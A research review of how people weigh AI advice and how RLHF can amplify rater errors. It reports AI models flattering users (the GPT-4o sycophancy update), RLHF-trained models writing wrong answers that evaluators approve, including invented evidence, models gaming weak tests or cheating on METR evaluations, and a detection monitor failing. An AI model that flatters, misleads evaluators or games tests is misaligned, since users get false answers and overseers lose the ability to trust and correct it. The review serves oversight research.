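where each error is the typical size of that person's or system's mistakes. The best weight is 0.5 for an equally good adviser and 0.8 for one whose errors are half as large. The overseer's 0.75 would be about right if the AI's errors were typically 58% as large as hers. In practice, people usually give advice less weight than it deserves, which Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, calls the most stable finding in the field.

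The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. If it is 0.5, everyone may have moved halfway to the advice, or half the people may have ignored the advice and the other half adopted it. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero.

Weight of advice also misses changes in confidence. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance from their own estimate. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that advice close to a person's own estimate may barely change it but still make the person more confident. If an overseer and an AI share a mistake, their agreement can therefore make the overseer more confident in the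 mistake while her weight of advice stays near zero.

### Advice from algorithms and from people

Researchers can test whether people prefer algorithms' advice by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

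In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it came from the algorithm. They gave both kinds of advice about 0.13 more weight on difficult photographs than on easy ones, and gave the algorithm's advice roughly another 0.04 on the difficult ones. This extra effect was about the same size in all three experiments, but Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty on people's preference for algorithms or the opposite effect.

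In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. They could look at the photograph and suspect that the advice was too high, but overseers who can't check an answer can't protect themselves this way.

The preference for algorithms also depends on the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice labelled as either AI or human, and described both sources as 80% accurate. People changed their answers more often after advice labelled as AI when identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph or someone's income level, but more often after advice labelled as human when spotting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs, since between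 62% and 67% thought AI was better than the average person at each of the first three tasks, while 80% thought people were better at spotting sarcasm.

Participants who changed their answers did so in much the same way whichever label they saw. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice, and then how much to change their answers. They found similar results with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

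Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found the same two stages with news articles partly written by GPT-2, an early language model. Students estimated how much of each article a human had written. When advice was far from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the distance toward it. The students gave GPT-4's advice more weight than advice from their peers, and the advice made them more accurate only when it was good.

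People may think highly of an AI adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A donation depends partly on the donor's values, so this result may not apply to questions with a correct answer.

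### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a chatbot on questions that have a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A famous example asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

In the first of the preprint's three experiments, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

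Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% probably overstates it, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. A better measure of the harm is how far accuracy fell when the chatbot was wrong.

The table shows the share of questions people got right in the first and third experiments, including those they answered without consulting the chatbot. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share the chatbot would need to get right before access to it improved people's average accuracy.

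| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the first experiment, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 14 points and correct ones raised it by 25. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it were slightly more accurate overall (about 51%) than people without it. The difference in confidence was larger, at 77% compared with 65%.

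In the third experiment, one group could earn a bonus of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and were slightly more likely to follow its correct ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Together, the money and feedback also improved people's own reasoning so much that a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped. This last comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

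In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. Without the chatbot, they got 33% right. Those who consulted it at least twice got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. Time pressure made a good chatbot more valuable but did not clearly make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

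### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before they had thought about a question. The alternative is to make people commit to an answer first. Fu and Hanaki describe a 2025 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed best when they got the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis, and worst without AI advice.

One likely reason is that a person with an answer of her own has something to check the AI's against, as Zhang and colleagues argued about the biographies. An independent answer also makes agreement more informative. Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of two-option questions and a system on 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. If both answer separately and agree, the chance that they are right is

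(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

If the overseer answers before seeing the system's answer and the two disagree, the system is right only 63% of the time, so she knows which answers need a closer look. But if she sees the system's answer first and always adopts it, they will agree on every question. Her agreement is then no evidence that an answer is right, and the chance that it is right stays at 80%.

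People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's (a weight of 0.51). They moved towards it whether it was better or worse than their own, and time pressure seemed to increase its influence. Committing first can also make people cling to their own answer when the AI's is better, which is more of a concern if the overseer is less accurate than the system.

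Many products show the AI's answer first, as search engines do when they put an AI summary above the results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to say "I don't know", but the effect of the advice remained. This matters for overseers who can pass a doubtful answer to an expert, because they will do so only if they recognise that they don't know.

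### When the pull is a bias

Moving towards an AI's answer is often sensible, so it isn't by itself evidence of bias. Collins makes this objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who had people predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, which was true in the training examples. In the first experiment's main task, they reversed some of its predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. People with 25 seconds for each decision disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than people with 10 seconds, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of less anchoring.

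Collins replies that the participants had good reason to trust the AI and didn't know it had become worse. In the second experiment, people with AI help did worse than people without it when the AI was wrong but better when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. He adds that a pass-or-fail prediction can't show whether someone started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to it because they had no reason not to.

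Collins thinks people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. He cites a 2024 review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI help usually did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This supports his view where the AI was better, but suggests that people gave the AI too much weight where the person was better.

A clearer test of bias is whether people move towards a value they know is worthless. The wheel of fortune experiment shows this bias, provided that participants believed the wheel was random. In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants that the advice was useless, but participants still moved their estimates towards it. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, and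 anchoring was as strong for useless advice as for good advice.

None of the experiments with AI advice passes this test. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was 80% accurate, and Bogert and colleagues did not warn theirs that some of it was far too high. The pathology study shows that people followed bad suggestions as well as good ones, but it doesn't show that they could have told the two apart. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their experiment comes closest to passing in the group that received feedback, but even those participants saw at most six of the chatbot's answers, too few to learn much about its accuracy. Lai and Tan's experiment with a machine described as 50% accurate also fails, since some participants may not have realised that guessing would do as well.

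An AI's answer would therefore probably still pull people's judgments even if they knew it was worthless, though these experiments don't establish this. If so, telling an overseer to disregard a number she has already seen may not be enough. If a safety evaluator learns that a risk score came from a faulty version of an AI, asking a colleague who never saw the score would be safer than trying to ignore it.

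## What happens when models are trained on such judgments

An overseer's mistake usually affects only the answer she is judging. It can do more harm if a developer trains a model on her judgments, because the model may then produce more answers like the ones she wrongly approves. Chatbot developers commonly train models on human judgments using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

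### From ratings to training

RLHF starts with a model that can already write passable answers. People rate these, most often by choosing the better of two. Since they can't rate the huge number of answers that training requires, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a single number, the reward. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula from the chatbot rankings, so a larger gap between two answers' rewards means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

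The chatbot then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − (distance from the starting model / training strength)

The second term discourages large changes to the chatbot, and it matters less when the training strength is higher. A simpler method leaves the chatbot unchanged, draws several answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest reward.

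In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and what reward it gets, which developers can easily confuse. Training directly raises only the reward, so it makes answers more correct only to the extent that the reward tracks people's approval and their approval tracks correctness.

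### How an error in the ratings becomes a target

Suppose raters care about correctness but are also swayed by a confident tone, and a model's average rating is

4 × share of answers that are correct + 1 × share that sound confident

Suppose raters give correctness four times as much weight as a confident tone. If raising accuracy from 60% to 65% increases the average rating by 0.2, then raising the share of confident answers from 20% to 100% increases it by 0.8. Almost any model can learn to sound confident, while higher accuracy may take knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks, so training would mostly change the tone. If raters couldn't detect errors at all, only the tone would affect the rating.

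Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's mistake get one reward and all answers that correct it get another. Their result then becomes

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(training strength × reward gap)

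where the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the gap is about 0.5. For a model that starts by agreeing with 20% of users' mistakes, the formula gives:

| Training strength | Share of mistakes the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

Training keeps moving the model towards whichever answer gets the higher reward, so it doesn't reproduce the raters' 62–38 split. This can also help the user. If raters preferred the correction 62% of the time, a training strength of 4 would reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%.

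### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

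The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

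The evaluators were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers had dropped people who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

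| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage-point increases in the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. In relative terms, that rate rose by about 60%. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

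The evaluators put as much effort into judging the trained models as the untrained ones. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained models' errors were harder to see. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, the kind of contradiction that made people doubt Theta's wrong answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

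The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models based on whether their answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests the problem came from the rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself.

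### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious flaws in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. With the general reward model, the reading model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing between two answers. The training software had cut each story to roughly the first 480 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

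Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They conclude that the missing information caused the original result, but another of their tests doesn't fully support this. When they removed the information again but kept the other changes, the model hardly learned to answer correctly, yet its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning may therefore have removed part of the original effect.

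They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors became more convincing. Even if those errors did, users might be better off because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. Suppose people's false-positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With 51 wrong answers in 100 before training and 28 after it, people would accept about 24 of them before (51 × 0.467) and about 20 after (28 × 0.702).

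Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as deliberate, since people who supervise models often can't check everything either. That fairly describes an overseer who can't verify an answer, but the model she is judging may be able to find the right answer, whereas Wen's reading model usually couldn't. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the information needed to determine the right answer, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. The programming result is less affected, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

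Other features of the experiment make it hard to generalise. The evaluators had three minutes, but most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. The evaluators were competent but not specialists, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts would do better. A much larger model would probably make fewer errors, but it might also be better at defending the ones it made. An experiment with 7-billion-parameter models can't show which effect would matter more.

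### Do raters prefer agreement?

In an influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in human ratings. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers differed in each of 15,000 pairs that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

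Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the model may have rejected the bare correction for giving no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they probably erred because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they were flattered.

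Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, while choosing the answer with the highest reward reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in three collections of human ratings, including the Anthropic one, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

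| Ratings | All pairs | User's factual claim valid | User's moral claim invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena voters are a worrying exception on moral questions. The differences between the collections suggest that it matters who rates the answers and what instructions the raters get. The study didn't train models on these ratings, so it can't show how much sycophancy each collection would produce.

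Reward models can learn to favor agreement, even if only weakly on average. Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score replies to questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, 64 replies agreed with the user and 64 corrected them. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the formula predicts.

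### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

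OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". These are OpenAI's own early conclusions, and it published no figures showing how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

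Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If people like being agreed with, a model trained to please them will also do well when a company asks whether they are pleased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes recent experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted sycophantic models more. The expert testers' unease was less precise than the user data but more useful, because the testers were applying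 a different standard. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such concerns even when user data look good.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because she may share the answer's mistake or enjoy hearing that she is right. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the requests. The withdrawn update fits this idea but doesn't test it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

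### Automatic checks and AI judges

Developers can avoid human error by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. But the programming model in Wen's experiment learned to mislead people when it was trained with an automatic check, because the check used two simple tests that were much easier to pass than the full set. A stricter check helps, as the experiment with true correctness showed, but models may still find ways around it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol recently cheated in METR's tests. Many answers that people can't check also have no automatic test.

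An AI judge can instead rate answers against written criteria. This removes human raters, but the criteria can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. A model then wrote criteria for each value without mention of sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

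The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each set of criteria and with an opposite set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This small difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. However, the researchers chose these values because they expected an effect, and twenty values picked at random produced differences in both directions.

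Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, training won't increase sycophancy and the model will otherwise stay as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. They haven't trained a model this way, and the method requires someone to know which beliefs are false. It could work for common misconceptions, but not for a user's mistaken view of an open question in mathematics.

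Asking a model to reason or check itself doesn't seem to be enough. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), misleading input from users cut the accuracy of three older open models from above 50% to below 20% on one type of question. Step-by-step reasoning often made matters worse, and instructions to check the answer or the question recovered less than 4 points. Monitoring a model's internal activity can also fail. Wen and colleagues tried a technique that was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

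Newer models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on about 3,300 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so a very low rate is possible, at least on this test. The study can't show which training methods led to the low rates.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21 for GPT-4o Mini, so a low rate without personal information doesn't guarantee a low rate with it. The grader also had notes on whether each user's claim was valid, which raters often lack. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend giving raters more help, for instance by having models debate the answer in front of them, instead of relying on non-experts' unaided judgment.

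## Procedures that give the overseer more evidence

Besides the answer itself, an overseer can be shown search results, passages from a source document, a second AI's opinion or, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, a debate. She can't tell whether the answer is right, but this material gives her questions she might be able to settle, such as whether a passage supports the answer. This works only if she can judge the new material better than she could judge the answer.

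### Search results beside an answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people notice false statements in a chatbot's answers. In August 2024 they had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write true, slightly false and badly false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then showed nine answers, three of each kind, to each of 560 Americans, who rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run the search themselves and upload a screenshot. These were the average ratings:

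| Group | True answers | Slightly false answers | Badly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered the ratings of false answers by about the same amount whether people were given the results or searched for themselves. The gap in ratings between true and slightly false answers was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Slightly false answers still scored above the middle of the scale, although the results included a correct answer about 91% of the time, so people can evidently miss a small error even when they have the right answer in front of them.

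Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the group without results did. The supplied results were just as relevant and correct, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount a system's evidence when it supports the system's own answer. Both groups with search results also rated the chatbot lower overall (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the group without them), so a company that makes errors easier to spot may get worse reviews.

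Unlike the participants described above, the 199 people in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) could choose whether to see search results. They answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, and the chatbot was right on three of them. They could open a Google search with a button, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

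Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

Visiting more of these pages did not predict more correct answers either. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because Yazan and colleagues had picked ones on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a genus, not a single animal. Consulting other AI tools did predict higher accuracy, but when the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot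 answers separately, this held only for the right ones, so it is poor evidence that a second chatbot helps people catch the first one's mistakes.

Search helps when most of the pages it finds are correct and relevant to the question, as in Nahar's experiment. There may be no such pages about an unrefereed proof or a novel treatment plan.

### The document, a passage or an AI's opinion

An overseer can check an answer against its source document, but reading the document takes time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the full document with two shortcuts. They used three articles about threatened animals and five questions on each, such as where the study took place and what it found. Each of 162 Americans judged 15 AI-generated answers, about 70% of which were right.

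One group could open the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and answer. A third saw an AI's explanation of the answer but not the article. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Aid | Time per correct decision | Correct decisions | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
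| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The calculation works because accepting a right answer adds equally to acceptance and to accuracy. The difference between the two therefore depends only on the wrong answers, which were 30% of the total:

share accepted − share of correct decisions = 0.30 × (2 × false-positive rate − 1)

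With the AI explanation, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.60.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and they were equally confident. But people who saw the AI explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who saw the passages. Like the lenient and strict overseers in the earlier example, these two groups tended to make opposite mistakes. Of the accepted answers, about 79% were right with the AI explanation and 91% with the passages.

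The explanation came from the same model that had produced the correct answers, which was instructed to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway. But participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The 60% therefore reflects what happens when people mistake a justification of an answer for a check of it. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

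Passages also have a weakness with answers that are lists or summaries, for which the evidence may be spread across an article. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that people who saw only passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the full article, perhaps because the passages didn't contain everything they needed. For a place name or a type of camera, the aids made little difference to accuracy. These results suggest showing passages for a single fact and the whole document for a summary.

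People can also have evidence and an explanation together. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker that labelled each claim true or false and stated its certainty. Participants could click to see two documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

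Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else (68% of the time). All but three people opened at least one document, but most people in the experiment with Theta never opened a link to a source. Having the text one click away, on the same page, probably helped, though Warren and colleagues also told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable and gave them little else to do.

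Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had explanations. Reading less saves time when the explanation is faithful to the documents, but it also removes a check on explanations that aren't. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved decisions. The option to ask for more research may also have made participants less likely to accept wrong verdicts, because they lost nothing by choosing it.

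Participants wanted to know the documents' sources, but the researchers had removed the names. Some looked for statistics instead and treated them as a sign of a respectable source. Evidence can therefore give people new cues to rely on in place of checking the output.

### Debate and consultancy

Documents are of little use if the overseer can't understand them or doesn't know where to look. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right.

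Suppose one system says that a bridge design is safe and another says it isn't. A judge who can't assess the whole design may still be able to recognise an error that the second system points out, such as a lorry's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. The hope is that a false answer has to rest on a false step, and that an equally skilled opponent will find it and show it to the judge. This works only if true arguments persuade better than false ones. The judge may choose wrongly if the first system can hide the mistake in a long, convincing argument, or if the second can invent a convincing mistake.

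Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In most experiments they make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

The early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they had no time to read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read and quote from a story that was hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters. In their study, stronger consultants were wrong as often as others, but judges agreed with them more often and so became less accurate.

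In both experiments, the debaters knew something that the judge could not look up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters finding the right quotation, a more elaborate version of what passages did for the readers of the conservation articles. Finding quotations is useful when a document is too long to read, but these experiments don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning.

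The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it might be in practice, because ordinary consultancy has the system argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it would actually give, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the system. If the system is right 75% of the time, a debate that raises people's accuracy from 50% to 70% beats ordinary consultancy but is worse than believing the system.

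### What people knew and the model did not

Before the debate experiments of 2023 and 2024, Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested a much simpler procedure, in which people chatted with a language model. They reported that these people answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts to find out why.

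On questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

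That strategy can beat both partners without anyone catching an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model gets 70% right, whichever questions they are. Together they score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

which is 9 points better than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the gain disappears.

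The transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy, because easy questions would also produce both short conversations and right answers. The researchers found no such pattern for questions about long stories that people had no time to finish, where prior knowledge would have been useless, so their explanation covers only part of Bowman's result. It also doesn't apply directly to the debates about hidden stories, because the judges could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

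Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer the questions unaided. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a single-turn debate, made up of an AI-written argument for each option. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, compared with 73% for people who had read the arguments and 69% for those who hadn't.

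The arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved by using the model. They made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, so some of the benefit may have come from scepticism rather than spotting the better argument. Their probability estimates were also less accurate overall.

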